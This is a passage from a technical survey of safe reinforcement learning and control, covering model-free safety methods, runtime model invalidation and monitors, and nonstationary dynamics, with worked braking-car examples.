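How far the known policy stays below the safety limit also matters. Suppose the limit is 0.05 collisions per run and the known policy causes 0.01. The learner can try something else once its uncertainty about the collision rate is below about 0.04. If the known policy causes 0.049, the uncertainty has to fall below 0.001. Statistical uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so in the second case the learner needs about 1,600 times as many runs of the known policy before it can safely try anything new.

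## Methods said to need no model of the dynamics

Researchers call a learning algorithm model-free if it doesn't calculate with a model of the dynamics. Some researchers also offer safety guarantees for model-free methods on systems whose dynamics are unknown. The two-pedal argument shows that a learner that starts with no knowledge can't be guaranteed never to fail, so each of these methods has to rely on some other knowledge or permit some failures.

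### SAILR: a backup and an estimate of its risk

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) presents SAILR, an algorithm that assumes no knowledge of the dynamics. The designer supplies a backup policy and a function Q(s, a), which estimates the probability of failure if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the backup policy. The action's advantage is this estimate minus the estimate for using the backup immediately. If the advantage exceeds a threshold η, the backup acts instead of the learner.

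Whatever the learner proposes, the discounted probability of failure during training is then at most

Q(start) + (σ + η)/(1 − γ)

Q(start) is the estimated risk of using the backup from the beginning, and γ is the discount factor. The dynamics enter through σ. This is the largest amount by which Q at any state and action falls short of the discounted risk one step later, averaged over the true next states. If Q never falls short, σ is zero.

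The bound holds for any dynamics because every Q has some σ. But with γ = 0.99, a useless Q gives a meaningless bound of about 9,900 per cent. Even if the backup's estimated risk is 0.1 per cent, η is zero, and Q is everywhere within 0.1 percentage points of an estimate with σ = 0, the bound is 20 per cent. If Q misses a crash that is certain to happen from even one state, σ is almost 1. To get a useful bound, the designer must know the backup's risk very accurately in every state, including the dangerous ones.

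SAILR requires less of the backup, which only has to be safe from the starting states. The learner trains as if every intervention ended the run with a penalty, so its final policy can run without the backup and be nearly as safe. In simulated robot tasks, SAILR had far fewer unsafe training runs than standard methods.

### SABRE: an expert who labels actions

In *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, Bennett, Misra and Kallus (2022) consider tasks in which people can recognise a dangerous action but can't write a formula that identifies one. Their example is a cleaning robot that must not roll off a staircase or over electrical cords. Between episodes, an expert labels actions as safe or unsafe in states the robot has already seen. The designer also supplies a policy that is always safe and a class of possible safety rules that contains the true one.

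The SABRE algorithm keeps every safety rule that agrees with the expert's labels so far. Apart from the known safe policy, it uses only policies that all the remaining rules count as safe. It rewards the robot for reaching states where the rules disagree, so that the expert's labels can rule some of them out. The guarantee that SABRE never takes an unsafe action therefore holds with certainty, not just with high probability. To guarantee a nearly optimal policy as well, SABRE needs an ordinary learning algorithm that provably works on systems of this kind.

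This certainty concerns the labels. They must account for whether the car can still stop, which depends on its brakes, and not just whether it is about to hit something.

An expert can see stairs and cords in a camera image, but not how hard a car can brake. Suppose she has to decide how close to an obstacle a car travelling at 20 m/s can be and still safely hold its speed for another 0.1 seconds. She believes that its braking deceleration b is 7 m/s², so she approves holding speed at 32 metres, because the car will travel 2 metres and then need 28.6 to stop. If b is really 5.5 m/s², the car will hit the obstacle at 8.4 m/s, even though it took only actions that she labelled safe.

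### Log barriers and smoothness

The survey *Machine Learning Algorithms for Improving Black Box Optimization Solvers* (2025) describes LB-SGD as safe reinforcement learning "without requiring explicit constraint models". *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Usmanova, As and colleagues, 2022), which introduced LB-SGD, states that it is impossible to guarantee safety without some assumptions on the constraints.

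LB-SGD adjusts a policy's parameters x to minimise a loss f₀(x) while keeping a constraint function f(x) below zero. It does this by minimising

f₀(x) − w log(−f(x))

where w is a small positive weight. The second term, the log barrier, rises to infinity as f(x) approaches zero, which pushes the search away from the limit. A long step could still jump over the barrier, so the algorithm also limits the length of each step to

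α/(2θ + √(αM))

Here α is the remaining margin −f(x), θ is the steepness of f in the direction of the step, and M is an upper bound on how fast that steepness can change. Each step then uses at most half the margin. If the first policy strictly satisfies the constraint, every policy the algorithm tries satisfies it with probability at least 1 − δ. Measurements are noisy, so the algorithm also needs a bound on the noise. If f is an expected cost, individual runs can still exceed the cost limit.

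In the braking example, M depends on the braking power b. Let x be the approach speed of a car that starts braking 30 metres from an obstacle, so that f(x) = x²/(2b) − 30. The slope of f changes at the rate 1/b, so the correct M is 1/b. Suppose b is 4 m/s² and the learner starts from a speed of zero. With the correct M of 0.25, its first step can take it to at most 11 m/s, and the car stops in 15 metres. A designer who believes that b is 9 m/s² sets M to 0.11, which allows a first step to 16.4 m/s. The car then needs 33.7 metres to stop and hits the obstacle at 5.5 m/s.

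Usmanova and colleagues argue that M is often easier to estimate than a Lipschitz constant, even for neural networks with smooth activation functions. Their method also handles many more parameters than SafeOpt can. However, the number of measurements it needs in the general case grows as 1/ε⁷, where ε is the permitted error, so halving the error takes 128 times as many measurements. They attribute a factor of 1/ε³ to safety.

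### Learning random dynamics with "no prior model"

Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025), in *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, write that they assume no prior model of the dynamics or of the safety function. They study systems with continuous random disturbances, such as a drone in turbulent wind. Their learner runs one control strategy many times, estimates how likely the system is to be safe at each moment, and then tries another strategy whose lower confidence bound on safety is high enough. The theorem needs four things:

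- The designer knows a strategy that is safe with probability at least 1 − ε.
- The designer knows that this strategy is likely to end in a state from which somebody can reset the system.
- The probability distribution of the state varies smoothly with the strategy, the time and the position.
- The designer knows upper bounds on the RKHS norms of the safety and reset probabilities, as functions of the strategy and time.

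The norm bounds appear in a remark, not among the paper's three numbered assumptions. Brogat-Motte and colleagues call them a reasonable minimum and suggest using a deliberately high value when the right one is unknown. But, as with B for the delivery car, it is hard to tell what counts as high.

The probability of 1 − ε also applies to each moment separately, not to a whole run. Suppose gusts push a car out of its lane for a tenth of every trip, at a random time. The car has a 90 per cent chance of being in its lane at any given moment, so the strategy meets the requirement with ε = 0.1, even though the car leaves its lane on every trip. For collisions, the bound covers the whole run if the model counts a crashed car as unsafe from then on.

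The learner also needs many runs. For very smooth dynamics, the theorem covers N strategies if the learner runs each about N³ times, ignoring constants. Trying 20 strategies would take 160,000 runs, and with ε = 0.1 the guarantee would allow about 16,000 of them to be outside the safe region at the same moment.

### Limiting the rate of failures

SafeOpt's guarantee can fail if its kernel or its norm bound is wrong. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) gives a guarantee that depends on neither but allows some violations. Its algorithm, Safe-BOCP, searches as SafeOpt does but adjusts the confidence band's multiplier β after every attempt. A violation raises β and a safe attempt lowers it slightly. If violations exceed the target rate by too much, β becomes infinite, and the algorithm uses only settings that the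 designer knew to be safe at the start.

When feedback is noiseless, at most a fraction α of the T attempts violate the constraint, whatever the constraint function is. Suppose α is 10 per cent, T is 100, and the update rate is 2, as in the paper's experiments. If the first attempt violates the constraint, the algorithm uses known safe settings for the next five. If the seventh attempt also violates it, the algorithm uses safe settings for the next eleven. The limit holds even if the Gaussian process's predictions are badly wrong, because the proof relies only on this use of safe settings after violations. With noisy feedback, the designer must also bound the noise, and the limit holds with probability 1 − δ.

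In a simulation with the wrong kernel, SafeOpt's target was zero violations, but its violation rate was above 30 per cent for a considerable part of the run. Safe-BOCP stayed within its 30 per cent target and found a setting that achieved 97.5 per cent of the best possible value, compared with 94.5 per cent for SafeOpt.

Zhang and colleagues state their theorem for every failure-rate limit α above zero, but it cannot hold over T attempts if αT is below 1. For example, a limit of 0.5 per cent over 100 attempts allows no failures, and the first attempt outside the known safe settings may fail.

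### Learning from a finite number of failures

In *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) say that unsafe events are unavoidable in model-free training, so they limit how many occur. In the simplest case, the learner chooses from a list of settings and permanently drops any setting that causes a failure. It never drops a perfectly safe setting, and each unsafe one fails at most once. If three of a car's 20 brake settings are unsafe, the learner crashes at most three times. But the learner needs 1,000 stops on average to detect a setting that fails once in 1,000 stops.

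For a system with states, the algorithm samples state-action pairs and rules out any pair that causes damage or can lead to a state with no acceptable action left. The expected number of samples needed to find all the unsafe pairs is at most

(L + 1) × |S||A|/ρ × log(|S||A| + 1)

where ρ is the smallest nonzero transition probability and L is the longest delay, in steps, before an unsafe action causes damage. For the earlier car with 400 state-action pairs, ρ = 1 per cent and L = 20, this is about 5 million samples. Each pair can cause damage only once, so there are at most 400 crashes. The algorithm runs without knowing ρ, but then nobody can tell when it has finished.

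A related paper by Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, allows up to Δ units of damage in each run, with probability one. The controller keeps track of its remaining budget and takes an action only if that budget is at least k(s, a), the smallest budget that is certain to be enough:

k(s, a) = max over possible s′ of [damage on the way to s′ + min over a′ of k(s′, a′)]

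This calculation requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. If every possible transition has a probability of at least 1 per cent, the car needs 1,429 samples of each pair, or about 570,000 in total, to find all of them with 95 per cent confidence. The "probability one" guarantee therefore holds only if the data are complete, which has a 95 per cent chance. The budget doesn't limit damage while the learner collects these samples, so collecting them requires a simulator or many expendable cars.

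A limit on every run is still much stricter than a limit on the average. In the paper's example, the learner can repeatedly accept one unit of damage for one unit of reward, or stop. If no run may exceed five units of damage, the best policy incurs exactly five in every run. If the limit of five applies only to expected damage, the best policy that ignores past damage exceeds five units in a third of its runs.

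### When failures are acceptable

A bounded failure rate is useful when each failure is minor and reversible. Zhang and colleagues test Safe-BOCP on film recommendations, where a rating below 4 out of 5 counts as a violation, and one disappointing film in ten does little harm. They also mention drug trials, where a violation is a compound with side effects. Bounding the failure rate is not enough in drug trials, because a headache and a death count equally towards it.

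A permitted rate also allows more failures as use increases. A collision rate of 0.1 per cent over a million stops means 1,000 collisions. A finite limit on the total number of failures doesn't grow with use, as long as the dynamics stay the same. A carmaker might accept twelve wrecked prototypes on a closed track with nobody inside, but one failure is too many if it injures somebody or destroys the only machine.

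A designer can try to make violations harmless by adding a safety margin, for example by counting a violation whenever a car stops less than 5 metres from the obstacle. Ten violations in 100 attempts would then be near misses if no car overshot the edge of the margin by more than 5 metres. Safe-BOCP limits how often the car overshoots but not how far, so the designer still has to know something about the brakes.

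Replacing the model can be worthwhile when the replacement is easier to obtain. For example, an operator may know from years of use that one setting is safe but be unable to write down any equations of motion. Other replacements, such as norm bounds, are harder to obtain than a rough physical model.

| Method | Promise | What must be known beforehand | Who could know it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAILR | Risk in training is at most the backup's estimated risk plus an error term | The unsafe states, a backup that is safe from the start, and an accurate estimate of its risk in every state | Engineers with data or a simulator that covers dangerous states |
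| SABRE | The learner never takes an action that the expert would label unsafe | Correct labels that look far enough ahead, a class containing the true safety rule, and an always-safe policy | Someone who can see the danger, or a brake engineer if it depends on stopping distance |
| LB-SGD | Every policy tried satisfies the constraints, with high probability | A strictly safe first policy, smoothness limits and noise bounds | Engineers who know physical limits, such as the weakest possible brakes |
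| Safe learning of random dynamics | At each moment, the system is safe with probability at least 1 − ε | A safe strategy that allows resets, smooth dynamics and norm bounds | Operators for the first strategy, but probably nobody for the norm bounds |
| Safe-BOCP | At most a fraction α of attempts fail | One safe setting, and a noise bound if feedback is noisy | Operators of an existing system and the makers of its sensors |
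| Dropping choices that fail | Each unsafe choice causes damage at most once | That the failures are affordable and the dynamics fixed, plus the smallest transition probability to know when to stop | The owner for the cost, and engineers who know the rarest faults |
| Damage budget | At most Δ units of damage per run, once sampling is complete | Every possible transition, or a simulator and the smallest transition probability | Engineers who have a faithful simulator and know the rarest faults |

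## Detecting a wrong model during operation

While a car is driving, its sensor data may contradict the assumptions behind its safety guarantee. Model invalidation means using observations to show that the assumed dynamics or the uncertainty set must be wrong. If a controller detects the error early enough, it can hand over to a backup before the wrong assumption causes a crash.

### What data can refute

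Suppose the designer assumes that b, the car's deceleration under full braking, lies in an uncertainty set from 6 to 8 m/s², and that the accelerometer errs by at most 0.5 m/s². Every reading during full braking should lie between 5.5 and 8.5 m/s². A single reading of 4.2 rules out the whole set. A reading of 5.7 is consistent with the set, even though a car with b = 5.4 could also produce it. A thousand readings of 7 on dry roads do not confirm the set for wet roads, because data cannot confirm an uncertainty set for conditions the system has not encountered.

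Control engineers turned this idea into a computation around 1990. In *Model Validation*, Smith and Doyle (1992) consider models with two kinds of uncertainty: noise added to the signals, and bounded perturbations that change how the system responds to its inputs. Given a record of inputs and outputs, they ask whether any combination of noise and perturbation within the bounds would reproduce the record exactly. If none would, the model is wrong. Otherwise the model is consistent with that record, but a later experiment may still refute it. Smith and Doyle therefore call "validation" a misleading term, and their 1989 conference paper had the more accurate title *Model Invalidation*.

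The test assumes nothing about the real system, because all the assumptions are part of the model. But the 1992 version requires frequency-domain measurements and noise of bounded energy, which Smith and Doyle call very restrictive for anyone designing an experiment. Poolla, Khargonekar and colleagues (1994) answer the same question in *A time-domain approach to model validation* using inputs and outputs recorded over time, which is how a running controller receives them.

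Smith and Doyle point out that an engineer can often blame a mismatch entirely on noise or entirely on the perturbations, so a generous allowance for noise can hide a wrong model. If the designer had allowed sensor errors of up to 2.5 m/s², a car with b = 4 would look consistent with b = 6. Their method finds the smallest noise and perturbation that explain the data. They suggest tracking these sizes while the system runs, since a slow rise may indicate wear and a sudden jump a failure.

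### A confidence test on a quadrotor

Fisac and colleagues built such a check into a learning controller. Their safe set comes from a bound on the unknown disturbance at each state, which is a 95 per cent interval from a Gaussian process. Recomputing the safe set from new data can take seconds or minutes, so they add a faster test to cover the time in between:

1. After each new measurement, update the Gaussian process's estimate of the disturbance.
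2. Compute λ, the probability under the new estimate that the disturbance at the current state lies within the old bound.
3. If λ is below a threshold λ₀, let the backup controller act. The backup also acts at the edge of the safe set, as it would without the test.
4. Return control to the learner once λ has recovered and the system is inside the safe set.

Suppose the car's old interval for b at the current state runs from 6 to 8, and new measurements lower the estimate to 6.2 with a standard deviation of 0.4. The probability that b is still within the interval is then 69 per cent. If the threshold is 80 per cent, the backup takes over without proof that b is below 6.

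The threshold λ₀ sets the balance between false alarms and late alarms. Just after a new safe set is computed, λ is 95 per cent everywhere. With λ₀ at 94 per cent, small deviations from the prediction would trigger the backup. With λ₀ at 20 per cent, the disturbance could be well outside the bound before the backup was triggered.

This test gives only a local guarantee. When the backup takes over, there is a probability of at least λ that it keeps the computed safety margin from shrinking at that moment, but the test doesn't cover the states that come next. Fisac and colleagues also describe a global test. It estimates the probability that the bound is correct along the boundary of at least one smaller region inside the safe set, which is all their theorem needs. That would give a lower bound on the probability of staying safe forever. However, it requires the joint probability that the bound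 holds at many points, and the numerical methods they cite can handle only about 25. In their experiments they used the local test, which they call a heuristic.

In one experiment, a quadrotor followed a slow up-and-down path while a learning algorithm improved its controller. The safe set allowed for a vertical disturbance of up to ±2 m/s², which was ample for normal flight. About 45 seconds into the flight, the researchers switched on a fan on the floor that blew sideways and slightly upward at the quadrotor. Staying level then disturbed the quadrotor's vertical motion in a way that the model did not include. Without the test, the quadrotor struck the ground repeatedly, even with its backup controller. With the test, which detected the mismatch near the floor, the quadrotor climbed away and avoided the affected region for the rest of the flight, without ever hitting the ground.

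Another flight showed that the test can also detect errors in a newly learned model. After 10 seconds of data, the quadrotor computed a new safe set that was too large. Its measurements soon approached the edge of the new bound, and the test kept the quadrotor away from the floor until it had computed a better model from 20 seconds of data.

The fan experiment compares only two flights. The disturbance also made early detection easier, because its effect grew as the quadrotor descended, so the first signs appeared while there was still room to climb.

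### Monitors derived from a safety proof

Some controllers come with a formal proof that every run of their model is safe. If the model allows every step the real system takes, the real run is safe too. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) derives runtime checks from this observation.

Their example is a water tank with level x and maximum level m. At least once every ε seconds, the controller measures the level and picks a flow f, which is negative when water leaves the tank. The model allows a step from level x to level x⁺ over t seconds if

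−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε, x⁺ = x + f × t, 0 ≤ t ≤ ε

and neither level is negative. Suppose the tank holds 90 litres, m is 100 and ε is 20 seconds. The controller may then choose an inflow of at most 0.5 litres per second, and after 10 seconds at this rate the level should be 95. If the sensor reads 97, the model cannot explain the step and the proof no longer applies.

A theorem prover generates these conditions automatically. It starts from the statement that some run of the model leads from the old state to the new one, and simplifies it until only arithmetic remains. The tank's computer then only has to insert the measured numbers. Checking only for an overflow would give no warning, because the check would not fail until the tank had overflowed.

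The method produces three kinds of monitor:

| Monitor | When it runs | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Controller monitor | Before a command reaches the actuators | The verified controller could have chosen this command |
| Prediction monitor | Before a command reaches the actuators | The next state will be safe even if the system departs from the model by a bounded amount |
| Model monitor | After each step | The model allows the change that the sensors measured |

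If a check fails, a fallback action replaces the controller's choice. The controller monitor can catch a learning program's bad decision in time, but the model monitor detects a physical deviation only after it has happened. Mitsch and Platzer acknowledge that the system may already be unsafe by then, so they add the prediction monitor. This monitor needs a limit on how far the real system can depart from the model, and they write that safety guarantees are impossible without any such limit.

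The prediction monitor also checks only one control cycle ahead. Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s brakes at 4 m/s² instead of the planned 6 m/s². If the weaker braking lasts for a single 0.1-second step, the car needs about 0.7 metres more than planned to stop. If it lasts until the car stops, the car needs 16.7 metres more.

A monitor built from an exact model would raise constant alarms, since real clocks drift and sensors are imprecise. The designer therefore has to include the expected errors in the model and prove it safe again. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) extends the chain of proofs to the program that runs on the machine, and tests the result on ordinary robot hardware. The accuracy of the physical model remains unproved, and the monitors check it as the robot runs.

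### Discarding refuted models

A failed check tells the controller that its model is wrong but not which model is right. In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, Fulton and Platzer start with a list of candidate models, each with its own safety proof and monitors. At every step, their algorithm does the following:

1. It removes every model that cannot explain the last transition.
2. It finds the actions that are safe under all the remaining models.
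3. It lets the learner choose one of these actions.

The designer builds the list of models by modifying a model and its proof together. The designer can add a disturbance to the equations of motion, make a stationary obstacle move in a circle, or fit linear equations of motion to recorded data.

Suppose the car's list contains b = 6, 7 and 8. The car must at first plan for 6 and brake at 33.3 metres. If a hard test brake lowers its speed by 0.7 m/s in 0.1 seconds, only b = 7 remains, and the car may wait until 28.6 metres to brake.

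The safety theorem assumes that the initial list includes an accurate model. That model is consistent with every transition, so the algorithm never removes it, and every action the learner takes is safe under it. The theorem also requires that at least one action always be safe under all the remaining models.

If the true b is 4, the same test removes all three models. The published algorithm has no rule for this case, because the theorem excludes it. Taken literally, the algorithm would permit every action, since any action is safe under all the models on an empty list. A designer should treat an empty list as an alarm. A more dangerous case is a list of wrong models that remain because the car hasn't yet done anything that would rule them out.

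Fulton and Platzer also describe an active version of their algorithm that, with some probability, takes a safe action that will rule out a model, if such an action exists. They prove that this version eventually identifies the true model, provided that in every state each wrong model has an action that rules it out and is safe under all the models. In a simulated cruise-control task, an unknown factor changed the car's acceleration from one episode to the next. Over 1,000 training episodes, their method had no crashes, whereas an earlier method had 204. The candidate models included the right one, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if it were missing.

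### Scoring a model's predictions

When the dynamics are random, a surprising transition may occur by chance even if the model is correct. *Alignment Monitoring* (Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues, 2025) therefore evaluates the model's predictions over many steps. Before each step, the model gives a probability for every possible next state. Once the next state is observed, the monitor scores the prediction, for example with the Brier score, which ranges from 0 for a perfect prediction to 2 for one that gave a wrong state probability 1. The monitor reports an interval for the average expected score so far. With a chosen probability, the interval contains this average at every step of the run, even if the system's behaviour changes.

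The monitor can also compare two models on the same data. Henzinger and colleagues tested this on eight standard benchmark systems, using two corrupted versions of each system's true model. The first version inverted the transition probabilities, so that likely events became unlikely. On average, the monitor needed 29 to 52 observations to establish that this version was worse than the true model. The second version added random noise to the probabilities. The monitor identified it as worse after 71 to 105 observations on five systems, but 1,000 observations were not enough on the other three.

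These results are fast for a method that assumes so little. But a car making ten observations a second needs almost three seconds to make 29, and at 20 m/s it travels 58 metres in that time. Henzinger and colleagues also state that the score gives little information about future predictions without further assumptions.

An average error score can hide the error that matters most. Suppose a model predicts 999 steps perfectly and is confidently wrong about the one step on which the car brakes hard. The average score is 0.002, but the 95 per cent interval after 1,000 steps still extends about 0.03 to either side, which is too wide to distinguish the score from zero. Henzinger and colleagues offer a weighted monitor for such cases. In their example, the system never leaves a group of safe states, according to the model. An unexpected move within the group is harmless, but a move out of it invalidates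 the safety claim, so the designer gives that move a much higher weight. The weighted monitor detected this error sooner than the ordinary one, although its intervals narrowed more slowly. To set the weights, the designer has to know in advance which transitions the safety claim depends on.

A related kind of monitor estimates the probability of an accident rather than the accuracy of the model. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) considers systems that the monitor can observe only through noisy sensors, such as an aircraft landing on a runway with vehicles nearby. The method learns an interval for each transition probability from simulated runs. During operation, the monitor computes the highest risk consistent with these intervals and the observations, and raises an alarm if that risk exceeds a threshold.

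Skurka and colleagues compared these monitors with an ideal one that used the true probabilities. On the smaller benchmarks, the learned monitors missed dangerous situations no more often than the ideal one, except on a version of a board game that omitted some state variables. Two methods that learned to predict risk without a model were much less accurate. Monitors that used observed frequencies instead of intervals underestimated the risk in almost half the cases on a benchmark with two robots. The intervals help most in rarely visited states, where they stay wide, so the monitor assigns a high risk.

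The learned model can be wrong. The proof that it converges to the true model assumes the right state variables, and the intervals come from the updating method of Suilen and colleagues, which has no coverage guarantee. The method did not finish within 12 hours on the largest benchmark, and its estimates on the second largest were far from the ideal ones.

### False alarms and detection delay

Making any of these checks more sensitive also causes more false alarms. If a check has a 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm each time it runs, and it runs ten times a second, it will interrupt the learner about 36 times an hour. Waiting for more evidence before raising an alarm reduces the number of false alarms but delays the detection of a wrong model.

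Suppose an accelerometer has Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 1 m/s², and the car raises an alarm when its average reading during full braking falls below 5 m/s². With one reading, a car with b = 6 has a 16 per cent chance of a false alarm. Averaging nine readings reduces the chance to 0.13 per cent but takes 0.9 seconds, during which a car at 20 m/s with b = 4 travels 16.4 metres.

An alarm may come too late to prevent a collision even if the monitor raises it immediately. The car in the earlier example assumes that b is between 6 and 8, so it starts braking at full force 33.3 metres from the obstacle. If b is really 4, it needs 50 metres to stop. The first 0.1 seconds of braking may be enough to show that b is outside the uncertainty set, but the car is already braking as hard as it can, so it still hits the obstacle at 11.5 m/s, as it would without a monitor.

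### Dynamics that normal driving does not reveal

The car could have detected the problem earlier only by doing something whose result depends on b. If it brakes gently at 2 m/s² when it is 100 metres away, the readings are the same whether the tyres can deliver 4 m/s² or 8 m/s², because both are enough. The friction limit shows only when the controller commands harder braking than the road surface allows. Control engineers call this a problem of excitation, because the input does not excite the uncertain part of the dynamics.

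A careful controller makes a wrong model harder to detect. The more smoothly a car drives, the less data it collects about its emergency braking, so its monitor may record accurate predictions right up to an emergency. Fulton and Platzer's active experiments address this, as long as a safe and informative action exists.

The hard test brake at 100 metres, mentioned earlier, is such an action. If the car brakes fully for half a second there, its speed drops by 3 m/s if b is 6 and by 2 m/s if b is 4. In the second case, the car is left travelling at 18 m/s with 90.5 metres remaining, and it needs 40.5 metres to stop.

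The designer needs a second, wider uncertainty set to decide how late the test can be. If b could be as low as 4, the test has to begin at least 50 metres from the obstacle, and if b could be as low as 2, at least 100. The car should keep its brakes fully on until the result is clear, so that it is already stopping while it waits. If it passes the test, it can release the brakes and rely on the narrower set, with its braking point of 33.3 metres. A monitor can therefore let a car drive less cautiously than the wide set would require, provided the test begins while the car can still stop in the wide set's worst case.

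The result applies only to the stretch of road where the car tested its brakes, so it would not reveal a patch of ice 30 metres from the obstacle. Braking hard for a test also wears the tyres and may cause a car behind to hit this one.

### Falling back on a refuted model

An alarm that the model is wrong may also cast doubt on the planned response, because a backup verified on that model loses its proof too. Fisac and colleagues compute the backup controller from the same model as the safe set, and Mitsch and Platzer's fallback action comes from the verified model.

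The backup may still be the right choice if the best action is the same under all plausible dynamics. In another of Fisac and colleagues' flights, the quadrotor fell towards the floor and the backup applied maximum thrust, which is sensible whatever the size of the disturbance. Full braking in a straight line is similar. In these cases the model determines when the backup must start, and an early alarm can make up for an error in that timing.

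Errors in the model matter more when the backup swerves. Suppose it avoids the obstacle by moving the car 2 metres sideways. With a sideways acceleration of 6 m/s², this takes 0.82 seconds, during which a car at 20 m/s travels 16.3 metres. If the tyres can deliver only 4 m/s², it takes 1 second and 20 metres. A backup that starts to swerve 17 metres from the obstacle will then clip it, even if a monitor has already established that the model is wrong.

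The designer can avoid this by proving the backup safe under the wider set and using the narrower one only for the learner's ordinary decisions. The car must then switch to the backup while the backup can still keep it safe under the wider set. If b can be as low as 4, the alarm must again come at least 50 metres from the obstacle.

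## Environments that change over time

Most of the guarantees described so far assume that the dynamics stay the same. In a nonstationary environment, the dynamics change over time, so a bound that was correct when the learner computed it can become false. For example, a bound on a car's stopping distance can become false as the brake pads wear.

### Drift, jumps and hidden states

A car's dynamics drift gradually when its brake pads lose a little stopping power every week, and change suddenly, or jump, when a leaking brake line halves the braking deceleration b between one stop and the next. *Geometry of Drifting MDPs with Path-Integral Stability Certificates* (2026) measures drift and jumps separately, along with changes in the speed of the drift.

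Other changes look like drift only because the state omits a relevant variable. Suppose a car's brakes deliver 8 m/s² when cold and 5 m/s² when very hot. On a long descent, a controller that observes only distance and speed will measure weaker braking from stop to stop. If the designer adds brake temperature to the state, one fixed rule describes every stop and the earlier theorems can apply again. Without a temperature sensor, a learner that has spent a week making cold stops in town may start the next descent predicting 8 m/s² again.

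Researchers call such an unobserved quantity a latent context. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models every change in the environment as a change in a latent context, and warns that violations can occur whenever the context changes faster than the learner adapts.

### Confidence sets that only shrink

Many learners keep only the values that are consistent with every confidence interval so far. This is sound if b is fixed, because every correct interval then contains b. Suppose tests in spring put a car's braking deceleration b between 7.8 and 8.2 m/s², and by autumn b has fallen to 7. However many tests follow, the combined interval can never extend below 7.8. A car travelling at 25 m/s that relies on this interval starts braking 40 metres from an obstacle and hits it at 8 m/s.

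If an autumn test gives an interval from 6.8 to 7.2, no value fits both seasons, and a runtime monitor can raise an alarm. A less precise test is more dangerous because an interval from 6.5 to 7.9 would produce a combined interval from 7.8 to 7.9, which looks very accurate but is wrong.

SafeOpt has the same weakness because it treats settings that were safe earlier as still safe. *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (Li, Zagorowska and colleagues, 2024) presents TVSafeOpt, a version that corrects this. TVSafeOpt widens an old interval by L(t), the most that the unknown function can change in that time step, before combining it with a new one. If b can change by at most 0.01 m/s² a day and 100 days separate the two tests, the spring interval widens to 6.8 to 9.2. Combining it with the imprecise autumn test gives 6.8 to 7.9, which contains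 the true value.

With probability at least 1 − δ, TVSafeOpt tries only settings that are safe at the time. This guarantee requires a correct L(t) for every step and a bound on the RKHS norm of a function that depends on both time and the setting. On artificial data, TVSafeOpt was safer than SafeOpt and found better settings.

The set of certified settings can now shrink, and the algorithm stops if the set becomes empty. A car at 25 m/s would still need a backup controller then. The guarantee covers a jump only if L(t) is large enough when it happens, so a designer who wants to cover a sudden loss of 4 m/s² at any time has to plan for that loss at every step.

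### How much data to keep

A learner can also deal with drift by discarding old data. Suppose a car uses its last w stops to estimate the probability that a stop ends in a skid, and this probability changes by at most 0.00001 per stop. By Hoeffding's inequality, with 95 per cent confidence, the observed frequency of skids is within √(ln(2/0.05)/(2w)) of the average probability over those stops. The data are on average about w/2 stops old, so that average can differ from the current probability by up to about 0.00001 × w/2.

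| Stops kept (w) | Sampling error | Error from drift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.136 | 0.0005 | 0.136 |
| 1,000 | 0.043 | 0.005 | 0.048 |
| 2,640 | 0.026 | 0.013 | 0.040 |
| 10,000 | 0.014 | 0.050 | 0.064 |
| 100,000 | 0.004 | 0.500 | 0.504 |

Keeping 10,000 stops instead of 1,000 makes the bound worse. The bound is lowest with about 2,640 stops, and more driving cannot bring it below 0.040. This minimum grows with the cube root of the drift rate, so the drift would have to be eight times slower to halve the minimum.

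The calculation relies on a limit on the change at each stop. *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (2026) proves a bound that allows the change to happen at any point in the period, including all at once just before the current step. This bound adds twice the total change to the sampling error. For 1,000 stops, the added amount is 0.02, compared with 0.005 under the per-stop limit.

The designer must know the drift rate in either case. Suppose 20 per cent of the last 2,640 stops ended in a skid, and the designer concludes that the current probability of a skid is at most 24 per cent. If the probability has really been rising by 0.0001 per stop, it is now about 33 per cent. The designer can use old data to estimate how fast the probability was changing, but not to put a limit on how fast it will change next.

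*Sharper Regret Bounds for Time-Varying Gaussian Process Bandits with Constant Exploration* (2026) assumes a known and fixed drift parameter, and leaves removing that assumption to future work. *Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters* (2023) tests for changes as they happen, without needing to know their rate. Li and colleagues object that this test may not trigger reliably during a change.

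### Variation budgets and restarts

Much of the theory limits the total change over the learner's lifetime rather than the change per step. *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu, 2020) defines the variation budget for transitions as the sum, over all steps, of the largest change in any next-state distribution from one step to the next. A budget of 2 allows a skid probability to rise by 0.00001 per stop for 100,000 stops, or to jump from 0 to 1 between one stop and the next.

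Learners with a variation budget usually discard old data, either through a sliding window like the one above or by restarting at intervals. Cheung and colleagues show that a plain sliding window can fail when the problem has states, because the window may combine transitions from different times into a model that was never accurate and in which some states seem almost unreachable. They fix this by widening the confidence intervals beyond what the data require. Their result limits lost reward but includes no safety constraint.

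*Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints* (Ding and Lavaei, 2022) adds the constraint and allows rewards, costs and transitions to all change within known budgets. With finitely many states, the algorithm discards its data at intervals proportional to (M/B)^(2/3), where M is the number of episodes and B is the variation budget. The interval shortens as the average change per episode, B/M, grows, which is the same trade-off as in the skid calculation.

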